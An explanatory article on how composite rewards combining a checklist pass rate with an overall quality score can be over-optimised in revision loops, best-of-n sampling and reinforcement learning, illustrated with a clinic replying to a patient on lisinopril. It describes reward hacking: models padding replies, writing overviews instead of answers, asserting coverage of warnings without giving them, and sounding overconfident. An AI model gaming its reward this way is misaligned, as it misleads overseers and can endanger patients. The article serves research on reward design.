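# Over-optimising a reward that combines a checklist pass rate with an overall quality score

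## The composite reward and the revision loop

A composite reward combines several scores of the same text into one number. One form in current use adds a checklist pass rate, which is the share of listed requirements the text meets, to a holistic score, which rates the text as a whole. Developers use the sum to improve what a language model writes. They may have the model revise a draft until the sum rises, or train it to write higher-scoring text from the start. Both scores are proxies, meaning measurable stand-ins for the intended quality of the text, and a proxy can rise while the intended quality stays the same or falls. Over-optimisation means continuing to raise a proxy after further gains have stopped improving the intended quality or started to harm it.

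Suppose a clinic uses a language model to draft replies to patients. A patient who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure reports a dry cough that has lasted three weeks and asks whether to stop the tablets. The clinic's doctors have written ten yes-or-no criteria for the reply. Two have a weight of 6 each: the reply should tell the patient not to stop the tablets before speaking to the prescriber, and it should name swelling of the face, lips or tongue as an emergency. The other eight have a weight of 1 each and cover lesser points, such as explaining that the drug is a known cause of dry cough, asking about fever and using plain words. A judge, either a person or a language model, answers yes or no to each criterion and also rates the reply as a whole from 0 to 10.

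Ten criteria is a realistic number. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded Google's AI-written summaries for medical searches against a median of 12 criteria each, with a range of 2 to 48. About three in ten criteria described content to avoid. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, checked each criterion in a separate request.

The checklist pass rate, c, is the weighted share of criteria that the judge says the reply satisfies:

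c = (a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₘsₘ) / (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ)

Here m is the number of criteria, aᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the judge says yes and 0 if the judge says no. The holistic score, h, is the overall rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The composite reward is

R = w·c + (1 − w)·h

where w, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose, sets how much the checklist counts. The item weights need not come from the designers. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) also lists systems that learn them from preference data, derive them from correlations among the criteria or adapt them during training.

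### The revision loop

A revision loop repeatedly drafts, scores and rewrites one text without changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced the pattern, using a single language model to write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it.

At the clinic, the model first writes a draft from the patient's message, and the judge scores it. Suppose the draft tells the patient not to stop the tablets and meets six of the lighter criteria, but leaves out the warning about swelling. It earns 12 of the 20 available points, so c = 0.6. The judge rates the whole reply 7 out of 10, so h = 0.7. If the clinic sets w to 0.7, R = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.63.

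The model next receives feedback on its reply. A failed criterion can serve as an instruction (add the warning about swelling), but a rating of 7 gives the model little to act on unless the judge adds a comment. On a task of rewriting a text with the opposite sentiment, Madaan and colleagues measured a score of 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. So the checklist probably influences the rewriting more than its weight in R suggests. The model then rewrites the reply, with the earlier drafts and comments in its prompt so that it can avoid repeating mistakes.

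The system now holds two versions and keeps the one with the higher R. Suppose the rewrite satisfies the two light criteria that the first draft missed, still omits the warning, and is so long that the judge lowers the rating to 6. Then c = 0.7, h = 0.6 and R = 0.49 + 0.18 = 0.67. The system keeps the rewrite, although it reads worse and still does not tell the patient about the one symptom that would call for an ambulance. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation, where a response misses a critical criterion and recovers the lost reward by satisfying easier ones. Additive aggregation, scoring each item separately and summing the weighted results, always allows this. Keeping the higher-scoring version guarantees that R never falls from one kept draft to the next, but it does not guarantee the same for the intended quality.

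Not every loop has this step. The basic algorithm of Madaan and colleagues returns the last rewrite. But they noticed that on tasks with several aspects of quality, such as inventing acronyms, one aspect could improve while another declined, so for those tasks they used numerical scores to choose which version to return.

A designer can end the loop after a fixed number of rounds, when R reaches a threshold, or when the judge declares the draft good enough. A judge often accepts the first draft, as the feedback model did on most questions in the Self-Refine runs of *ATLAS* (2026), a comparison of methods for spending extra computation on a question. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) treats stopping as a decision problem, in which another round is worth running only if the expected improvement exceeds the cost of calling the model again. This rule measures improvement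 only by the score, so it can save money but does not protect against a score that no longer tracks quality.

Loops of this kind are now a commercial product. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Define outcomes* describes a grader that checks a draft criterion by criterion and returns the failures to the writing agent. The grader works in a separate context window, so it does not see the writer's reasoning. The loop ends when the draft satisfies the checklist or reaches the limit on rounds, which is 3 by default and can be set as high as 20. In *Outcomes*, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) give the example of a grader that opens every link in a cited research brief and checks every quotation. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), the feature also suits subjective qualities such as brand voice, and in Anthropic's own tests it raised task success by up to 10 points over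 a standard prompting loop. One customer, the writing service Spiral, returns only drafts that pass the grader's check. These graders use only a checklist, whereas a composite loop also uses an overall quality score.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

A system can optimise the same R without any rewriting. In best-of-n sampling the model writes n separate drafts, the judge scores all of them, and the system returns the one with the highest R. A larger n optimises R more strongly. If no two drafts tie, the returned draft is on average at the n/(n + 1) quantile of the score distribution, so with 16 drafts it comes from about the 94th percentile. As in a revision loop, the model itself does not change.

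In reinforcement learning, researchers call the model the policy because they treat it as a rule for producing responses. The policy answers thousands of prompts, the judge scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples a group of responses to the same prompt and trains the policy towards those that score above the group's average and away from those below it. Many set-ups also include a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities drift from those of the starting model. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

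OpenAI's *Graders* describes a feature, which the company is now phasing out, that lets customers write a formula to combine the results of several graders into one training score. The guide's example averages a score for matching the name and a score for matching the email address, so an answer with the wrong email address can still earn up to half of the reward.

Over-optimisation is more serious in training than in a revision loop, because a policy that has learned to pad its replies does so for every patient, including those whose questions never appeared in training. A revision loop that goes wrong spoils one reply, and someone can compare the drafts side by side.

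### Where checklist rewards came from

Reinforcement learning had worked well on mathematics and code, where a program can verify the answer. Checklists offered a way to extend it to questions with no single right answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) assembled about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts and had a language model write a checklist, which many papers call a rubric, for each prompt from a reference answer. One medical prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its checklist puts a weight of 5 on applying the dosing formula and 5 on recommending about 150 mEq, with smaller weights for explaining the partial correction, showing the working and using the patient's data. The formula gives 780 mEq, so an answer that applied it correctly but recommended that full dose would still earn some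 of the points.

Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways to turn such a list into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge scores each item separately and a formula takes the weighted average, which is the checklist pass rate c. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole checklist with the response, decides how to weigh the items, and returns one rating from 1 to 10. The holistic score h in a composite reward is also a single overall rating, but the judge gives it without the checklist.

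They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using GRPO with 16 responses per prompt and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The best variant used implicit aggregation. Compared with training on a direct 1-to-10 rating, it scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written criteria, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Both figures are relative gains. The HealthBench evaluation was only partly held out, because its criteria played no part in the optimisation but GPT-4o-mini scored both the training and the test. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but depends far less on a judge's scoring.

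In the same month, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, described checklists for 130,000 instructions from real conversations. Each item was a yes-or-no question with an importance weight from 0 to 100. A larger model graded responses on every item, and where a short program could also check the item, such as whether a required word appeared, they averaged its result with the model's grade. They sampled two responses per instruction and kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item. They then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation instead of GRPO, making the response with the higher weighted score in each pair more likely relative to the other.

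The trained model improved on its starting point, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by 5.4% on FollowBench and 6.9% on InFoBench, which both test how well a model follows detailed instructions, and by 6.4% on Arena-Hard, which is built from ordinary user requests. Like the gains Gunjal and colleagues report, these are relative, but the baseline is the starting model rather than a rival reward, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

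In early runs by Viswanathan and colleagues, the models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response when the user wanted the response itself. The researchers took this as a sign of reward hacking, meaning that the model had found a way to score well without doing the task. They then added a catch-all item, close to a small holistic score, to every checklist at the maximum weight. The item covered whether the response addressed the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and whether its tone matched the context.

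The same worry is the reason for adding a separate h. Checklist items are specific, and when the reward is low, the failed items show why. But the items cover only what someone thought to write down, and an overall rating can catch a reply that is incoherent, cold or misleading in a way that no item describes. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that items scored one by one can miss trade-offs across the whole response, while a single overall score is harder to interpret and less reliable on strict instructions. The paper's reward has exactly the form of R when a prompt contains no constraint that a program can check.

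This is a good reason to use both scores if they err in different ways, but we can't safely assume that they do. Weng and colleagues used the same language model for the checklist items and the overall rating, and if that model tends to score long, confident answers too highly, it could well do so in both.

### Goodhart's law

The general principle is Goodhart's law. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023, *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*). For example, banks could easily invent new kinds of financial asset once a government began to control the old ones. The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997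 article on the auditing of British universities. McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin.

Hennessy and Goodhart model people who know a scoring formula and can alter their own data at a cost. In the model, people alter an input more when it has a larger weight and less when it is costly to alter. By the same logic, the items on the clinic's list most open to gaming would be those with a high weight and an easy way to get a yes.

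Writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, adopted the law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four mechanisms. In the regressional kind, the proxy is an imperfect indicator of the goal, so choosing the highest scores partly means choosing errors that happened to raise the score. In the extremal kind, optimisation leads outside the range where proxy and goal were correlated. The causal kind arises when the two merely share a cause, and the adversarial kind when someone manipulates the proxy on purpose. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example of the causal kind that fits the clinic well. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward may come to favour length, and selecting on that reward then yields longer answers that are no better.

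When a reward and the intended quality disagree, the judge may have been wrong before any optimisation began. The gap may also have widened under optimisation while the quality still improved a little, or the quality may have fallen. Invented figures for the clinic's reply illustrate these differences, with quality measured by the rating from 0 to 1 that the clinic's doctors would give.

| Situation | R, first draft | R, last draft | Quality, first draft | Quality, last draft |
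|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge wrong from the start | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Gap widens | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Quality falls | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The last draft's reward is higher than its quality in every row, so the last drafts alone don't show that the revisions helped the patient in two cases and hurt in one. OpenAI recommends detecting "grader hacking" by looking for models that score highly with the grader and poorly with human experts. If run only once, after training, this check would also flag a grader that had always been too generous. Telling these cases apart requires measuring quality both before and after optimisation.

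Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, took such a starting measurement on answers from a model that had not yet had any checklist training. GPT-4o-mini credited about 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science criteria that the majority of a panel of three stronger models rejected. With this judge, the gap widened during training. They also distinguish a judge's mistakes from omissions in the checklist, which would remain even if the judge scored every listed item correctly.

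El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Both count as over-optimisation, but a widening gap between the measure and quality does not while quality is still rising.

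## Theory: how a weighted sum comes apart from quality

A weighted sum can put the worse of two drafts first even when the judge marks every checklist item correctly. Suppose the clinic now gives its ten criteria equal weight. Draft A tells the patient to keep taking the tablets until they have spoken to the prescriber, which is the decision that matters most. It also satisfies five of the other nine criteria, so c = 0.6, and the judge rates it 0.8. Draft B tells the patient to stop the tablets today but satisfies all nine of the other criteria, so c = 0.9. The judge rates it 0.7. The composite rewards are

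R(A) = 0.6w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.2w

R(B) = 0.9w + 0.7(1 − w) = 0.7 + 0.2w

Draft B wins whenever w exceeds 0.25. At the clinic's setting of 0.7 it wins easily, by 0.84 to 0.66.

Lowering w below 0.25 would fix this case, but only because the holistic score ranks the two drafts correctly. Suppose draft B is also longer, and the judge raises its holistic score to 0.85 because of the length. Then R(B) = 0.85 + 0.05w, which is higher than R(A) at every w from 0 to 1. Changing w can change the ranking only when the two scores disagree, so it can't correct an error that both make.

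Changing the weights inside the checklist can help more. If the criterion about not stopping the tablets has a weight of 6 and the others a weight of 1, draft A's pass rate rises to 11/15 and draft B's falls to 9/15. Draft A then gets the higher reward at any w above about 0.27, even with the inflated rating for B. This works only if the doctors listed the decisive point and knew in advance that it was decisive for this patient, and the judge scores it correctly.

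A clinic that only selects among finished drafts can also change w later and rescore the same drafts, but a policy trained on one value of w has that value built in. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) argues that training on one fixed weighting makes a model less flexible when objectives are uncertain and can amplify an error in the reward. Training on a fixed weighting can be better, however, when people find it hard to apply their own weights afterwards.

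### Selecting on noisy scores

Suppose instead that both scores are right on average and err only at random. Let q be the quality of a draft, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across drafts. Put both scores on the same scale, so that one equals q + e₁ and the other q + e₂. Each error has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to quality, and the two errors have a correlation of ρ. The mean of the two scores is then q plus an error whose variance is

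v = (1 + 1 + 2ρ)/4 = (1 + ρ)/2

The mean score itself has a variance of 1 + v. If all these quantities follow normal distributions, the best of 16 scores lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 1.77 × √(1 + v). Quality accounts for 1 of the 1 + v units of variance, and with normal distributions it also accounts for that share of any high score. Multiplying the two gives

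expected quality of the winner = 1.77/√(1 + v)

| Score used to pick the best of 16 drafts | v | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality itself | 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
| One noisy score | 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Mean of two, independent errors | 0.5 | 2.16 | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| Mean of two, errors correlated at 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.43 | 1.28 | 1.15 |

A second score adds 0.19 to the winner's quality if its errors are independent of the first score's, but only 0.03 if the errors are correlated at 0.8. More judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the variance of the average error can't fall below the correlation ρ. At ρ = 0.8, even an unlimited number of scores would give a winner with a quality of 1.32, which is lower than with two independent scores. Unequal weights don't help either. The variance of the combined error is v = 1 − 2w(1 − w)(1 − ρ), which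 is smallest at w = 0.5 and equals 1 at every w when the errors are identical.

In this model, both the gap and the winner's quality grow with the number of drafts. When errors are correlated at 0.8, going from 16 drafts to 100 raises the gap from 1.15 to 1.64 and the winner's quality from 1.28 to 1.82.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is unrelated to quality. When both follow normal distributions, the expected quality of drafts that score above a high threshold is roughly the threshold multiplied by

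(Var(q) + Cov(q, e)) / (Var(q) + Var(e) + 2Cov(q, e))

When the covariance is zero, the multiplier is 1/(1 + v), the same share as in the clinic's calculation. It turns negative only if the covariance is below −Var(q), and then higher scores go with worse drafts from the start. So normally distributed errors can't make quality rise and then fall. Majka and El-Mhamdi also prove that the correlation between score and quality among the selected drafts shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, even while quality keeps improving. They call this the benign form of the law. A clinic that checked only its top-scoring replies might find almost no relation between the score and the doctors' opinion, even though selecting on the score had worked.

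### Four ways for c and h to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call the effect in the noisy-score example regressional Goodhart and consider it unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* describes it as the easiest variant to beat, by using Bayes' rule to discount high scores. These views are compatible because discounting corrects the estimate of the winner's quality (to half its score, in the example with one noisy score) but leaves the drafts in the same order if the judge is equally noisy on all of them. Discounting changes the choice only if the clinic knows that some drafts, perhaps the long ones, get noisier scores than others.

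The extremal variant concerns unusual texts. Among ordinary drafts, a reply that meets eight criteria is probably more careful than one that meets four, but a reply that meets all ten by giving each its own sentence may be too long for a worried patient to follow. The holistic score has the same weakness if the designers checked the judge only on ordinary drafts. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it was designed to measure. A rating out of 10 also barely distinguishes between drafts once most of them earn a 9 or a 10.

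The causal variant matters most for revision loops, because a loop edits replies to raise the score as well as selecting replies by it. Suppose one checklist item is that the reply asks about fever. A writer who asks this unprompted is probably considering an infection as another cause of the cough, so the item is a sign of good reasoning. In the loop, the model adds the question because the item failed. The item now passes, but the reasoning behind the reply may be no better. Adding the warning about swelling does improve the reply, because the patient needs the warning itself.

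*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an extreme example of how rewarding a step towards a goal can go wrong. In its model, the agent earns a large reward for reaching the goal but must then spend a long time elsewhere before it can earn more. If the intermediate step earns even a small reward, the agent gets more by staying there indefinitely than by going on to the goal. There is little room for this in a single reply, but there would be more in a long conversation where every follow-up question earns credit.

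Manheim and Garrabrant name one form of the adversarial variant after the story of a colonial bounty on dead cobras, which supposedly led people to breed them. Training is similar, because the reward shapes what the policy pursues, and the policy may find a way to earn it that the designers never considered. It might raise c by stating that the reply covers the emergency symptoms without naming any, or raise h by sounding more certain than the evidence allows. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) says that its experiments were not expected to capture this variant, because the models were not powerful enough for adversarial strategies, and warns that its results might not hold for models that are.

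### Omitted features and limited room

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, optimising an incomplete reward must eventually do harm. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. A constraint limits how much of them the world can contain at once, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The person gives a robot a reward that depends on only some of these attributes, and the robot gradually changes the world to maximise it. If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could raise its reward further by trading some of an omitted attribute for more of a rewarded one.

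Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its value is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100, so the best state is 5 for each, a total of 20. Suppose the reward covers only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can go below 0. The reward is then highest when these two are each about 7.07 and the other two are 0, a total of 14.1. A system that started at 2, 2, 6 and 6, a total of 16, could pass through the best state and still end up below its starting value. They find that value eventually drops below its starting level whichever two attributes the reward covers.

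Pushing an omitted attribute to its minimum is not always disastrous. By the main theorem, optimisation ends below any given level of value if two conditions hold. First, for every level of value, the set of states that are both possible and at least that good must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds, for example, if value and cost are each sums across the attributes, every extra unit costs at least some minimum amount, and the value of an extra unit relative to its cost shrinks towards zero.

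In the clinic example, the limited resources are the length of the reply and the patient's attention. An omitted attribute might be kindness, or the truth of a dosage claim that no criterion mentions. A first draft usually has room to spare, so early revisions can satisfy more criteria without making anything else worse. Trade-offs begin once the reply is full. We can't tell from the theorem how many rounds that takes, because it describes the end point of optimisation, and a three-round loop may stop well before that. Quality scored from 0 to 1 also can't become "arbitrarily bad" in the literal sense, although one false sentence about dosage could still make a reply unacceptable.

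Economists had studied the same problem in employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides attention among several tasks, where the strain on the worker depends only on the total attention given. Higher pay for one task then leads the worker to give the others less attention. They cite the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, where opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for tasks that compete with it, and sometimes a fixed wage is best. In a revision loop, weaker incentives would mean fewer rounds or fewer candidate drafts.

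In this model, noisy measurement makes a worker's pay uncertain, and the employer has to compensate the worker for that risk. A language model needs no such compensation, but Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their analysis does not depend on risk aversion, and the diversion of attention toward easily measured tasks still applies to AI. They also recommend giving those tasks to one worker and the rest to another. The clinic could likewise use one step of the loop for format and required wording, and a separate step for the medical advice.

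Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems. A system spreads limited effort over several aspects of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. A number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the system's behaviour follows the reward instead of the designers' own values. Each aspect has a distortion index,

D = λ(r/u) + (1 − λ)

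where r is the weight of the aspect in the reward and u is its weight for the designers. An aspect that the evaluation does not cover has r = 0, so D = 1 − λ, the lowest value possible. Wang and Huang prove that such aspects never get more effort than they would under the best allocation, and that total quality falls short of the best.

This is a shortfall from an ideal, which is a weaker result than a decline over time. A small example shows how a decline could follow. Suppose two aspects have equal value, the evaluation covers only one of them, and r = u = 1. The quality of each aspect is the square root of the effort it receives, and total effort is 1. An even split is best and gives a total quality of 1.41. If λ is 0.5, the covered aspect gets 80% of the effort and total quality is 1.34. If λ is 0.9, it gets 99% and total quality is 1.09, although the score on the covered aspect is now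 almost 1. So if training raises λ, the score rises while quality falls. The proof treats λ as given, and only experiments can show whether training raises it.

The damage is smaller when the same effort improves several aspects of quality. A model that works through the dosage properly to satisfy a listed criterion will probably also make fewer mistakes in unlisted claims. Wang and Huang accept that this reduces the distortion, but the distortion persists as long as some uncovered aspect is not perfectly correlated with the covered ones.

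To cover what the checklist leaves out, the holistic score must drop when an unlisted aspect gets worse, by about as much as the designers would mind. A judge that reads the whole reply but misses a false dosage has in effect left dosage out of h too. Wang and Huang argue that a holistic score can't solve the problem because a single number, however complex the model that produces it, lets a system optimise in only one direction. This argument fails because the designers' objective in their own model is also a single number, and a score that matched it would lead to the best allocation.

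A weighted sum can also fail when it covers every aspect of quality and measures each correctly. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on mathematics problems with rule-based rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. With equal weights, a correct answer that is badly formatted and too long earns 1 point, while a wrong answer that is well formatted and short enough earns 2. If both appear in the same group of responses, GRPO gives the wrong one a higher advantage. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the average reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while its accuracy component fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Recovery from there is difficult because groups with no correct answer give no signal about accuracy, and if every problem were equally hard, almost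 half of the groups of eight responses would now have none.

The effect depended on the starting model. Under this reward, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy over three sets of test problems fell from 55.9% to 37.5%, while DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base's rose from 8.5% to 15.9%. Qwen3-4B-Instruct could already solve many of the problems, so its accuracy had much more room to fall.

### The angle between reward and quality

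Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why quality can rise and then fall. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting less. The points for all policies form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to the direction in which that reward increases fastest. The angle between two such directions, measured within the space that policies can reach, shows how far the two rewards disagree. An angle of zero means that they rank all policies identically.

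A walker who wants to go north follows a compass that points 60 degrees too far east. Each step still takes the walker half a step north, until they reach a wall that runs from north-west to south-east. The only way to get further in the compass's direction is then to follow the wall south-east, so every step takes the walker further south. Similarly, when optimisation reaches a face of the solid, it continues along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and true reward may fall. For the clinic's replies, the length limit could act as such a wall.

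Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly drawn true rewards and proxies at various angles to them. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The fall was more likely when the angle was larger and the optimisation stronger. Because the rewards were drawn at random, the 19.3% does not estimate how often a loop for writing text would fail.

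In the same geometry, the holistic score adds more to the checklist when their errors are less correlated. Suppose c and h correspond to directions of equal length, each 60 degrees away from the intended quality. If their errors are at right angles to each other, the direction of their average is 51 degrees away. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is 59 degrees away, so the second score adds almost nothing. Errors in opposite directions would cancel and leave an angle of zero.

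Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping training before the true reward falls. Designers first state the largest angle they think possible between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the gain in the proxy, relative to the change in the policy's behaviour, drops below a threshold that depends on this angle. The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it stopped training so early that it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the true angle is larger than the stated one, the guarantee no longer holds. A clinic could estimate the angle by having doctors rate a sample of replies, but it would have to guess about the kinds of reply that only strong optimisation produces.

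### Rare but large errors

Training does not reinforce every scoring error. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that training will generally not make a response more likely if its mistaken score is still below the policy's initial average. The exception is a response that closely resembles high-scoring ones, since training can make it more likely along with them. A judge can therefore overrate poor drafts without much harm, provided that their scores stay below that average. The dangerous errors are those that give bad drafts top scores, and they may be too rare to affect the judge's average accuracy.

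*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the reward as true quality plus an error, and considers responses selected because their reward exceeds a threshold. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavy tail, while quality has a lighter one, the expected quality of the selected responses returns to the average of all responses as the threshold rises. This happens because a very high reward is much more likely to come from a huge error than from great quality. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising with the threshold.

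A KL penalty does not prevent over-optimisation when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. A policy can copy the original model almost all the time and, very rarely, produce a response that mistakenly receives an enormous reward. Its average reward can then be arbitrarily high while the penalty stays close to zero.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, which are trained to score responses. They scored 30,000 random sequences with each model and used one of them to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The score distributions mostly looked normal, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed. A composite reward rules out the catastrophic case because c and h always lie between 0 and 1, so the reward is bounded.

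Quality can still fall when the score is bounded. Suppose the judge ranks drafts perfectly, except that 1% of them contain a phrase that earns the maximum score whatever their quality. Suppose also that no other draft reaches the maximum, and that the drafts with the phrase are of average quality, which is 0 on the earlier scale.

| Drafts | Chance that a flawed draft wins | Winner's expected quality | With a perfect judge |
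|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.50 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.92 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 0.00 | 3.24 |

An error in a draft's score only has to be large enough to place that draft above every accurately scored one, and a search through more drafts is more likely to find such an error.

The bound also has a drawback. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, which would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses if its designers clipped the reward to a fixed range. The consequences of medical replies are similarly uneven. Telling a patient with a swollen tongue to go to bed does far more harm than writing a clumsy sentence, and a scale from 0 to 1 leaves little room to show the difference.

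The reassuring results for light tails assume that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues believe is not true in practice. They suggest that this dependence may explain why quality fell in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In one of their examples, the judge scores very good and very bad drafts exactly, but its scores for middling drafts are noisy, though right on average. Strong enough selection for high scores then picks middling drafts that scored too high by chance, so quality can't keep rising as it would with independent errors.

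The usual advice to prefer lighter-tailed errors can also fail when the error depends on quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that long-tailed errors favour the harmful form of Goodhart's law. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to occur where quality is low. In this case, selection drives quality down to its minimum, below the average of the unselected drafts, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold cuts expected quality to a quarter when the tail parameter is 3 and to an eighth when it is 4. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave the combination of several proxies to future work.

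### How revision loops differ from the models

The calculations for the best of 16 drafts assume independent attempts, so they don't apply directly to 16 rounds of revision, where each draft starts from an earlier one. Rewriting can make a reply far better than anything the model would produce in one go, but it can also preserve a mistake. If the judge overrates long replies and a long draft wins the first round, the later drafts will probably be long too, and the judge will overrate them as well.

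The scores also change in steps, although they are continuous in the models. With ten equal criteria and w = 0.7, satisfying one more criterion adds 0.07 to R, and one more point out of 10 on the overall rating adds 0.03. A loop that keeps the higher-scoring version would therefore accept a rewrite that the judge rates two points lower if it satisfies one more criterion. Once a draft satisfies all ten criteria, c is at its maximum and R can rise only through h, even if h has little weight.

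Most of the theorems also assume a fixed reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider the case where people can revise it. If the reward always covers the attributes that matter most at that moment, and each period of optimisation is short enough, they can guarantee an improvement. At the clinic, the doctors might drop criteria that every draft already satisfies and add whatever the latest draft has got wrong. The guarantee also requires that the optimiser sacrifice no more of the omitted attributes than it must to improve the rewarded ones. Without that condition, the safest policy in the model is to switch the optimiser off immediately, because even a brief period of optimisation could sacrifice a great deal for a tiny gain in reward.

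## Simulations in which the true reward is known

Designers cannot use the theorems to work out how far they can optimise a real language model before quality falls. Measuring this takes quality ratings at many levels of optimisation, and collecting that many from humans is expensive. Simulations avoid the expense by treating one scorer, the gold scorer, as the truth. Researchers build an imperfect version of it, either by training a second scorer on a limited number of its judgements or by adding a known bias. They optimise a language model against the imperfect version alone, then score the results with both scorers and plot each score against the amount of optimisation.

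At the clinic, one senior doctor's opinion would count as correct by definition. A judge would learn to predict that doctor's ratings from a few thousand examples, and the doctor would then rate the replies the judge scored highest.

### Gold and proxy reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold scorer was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences. They used it to compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, always labelling the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. They then trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reused the design to test whether groups of reward models reduce over-optimisation. It explains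 that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxies because real human preferences are also too complex for a proxy to capture fully.

The amount of optimisation is d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. For best-of-n sampling the divergence depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms, so d is 1.35 for 16 drafts, 2.43 for 1,000 and 3.16 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues found that these two formulas fit the gold score R, measured from the initial policy's average:

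R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The coefficient α sets how steeply the gold score climbs at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The second formula fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

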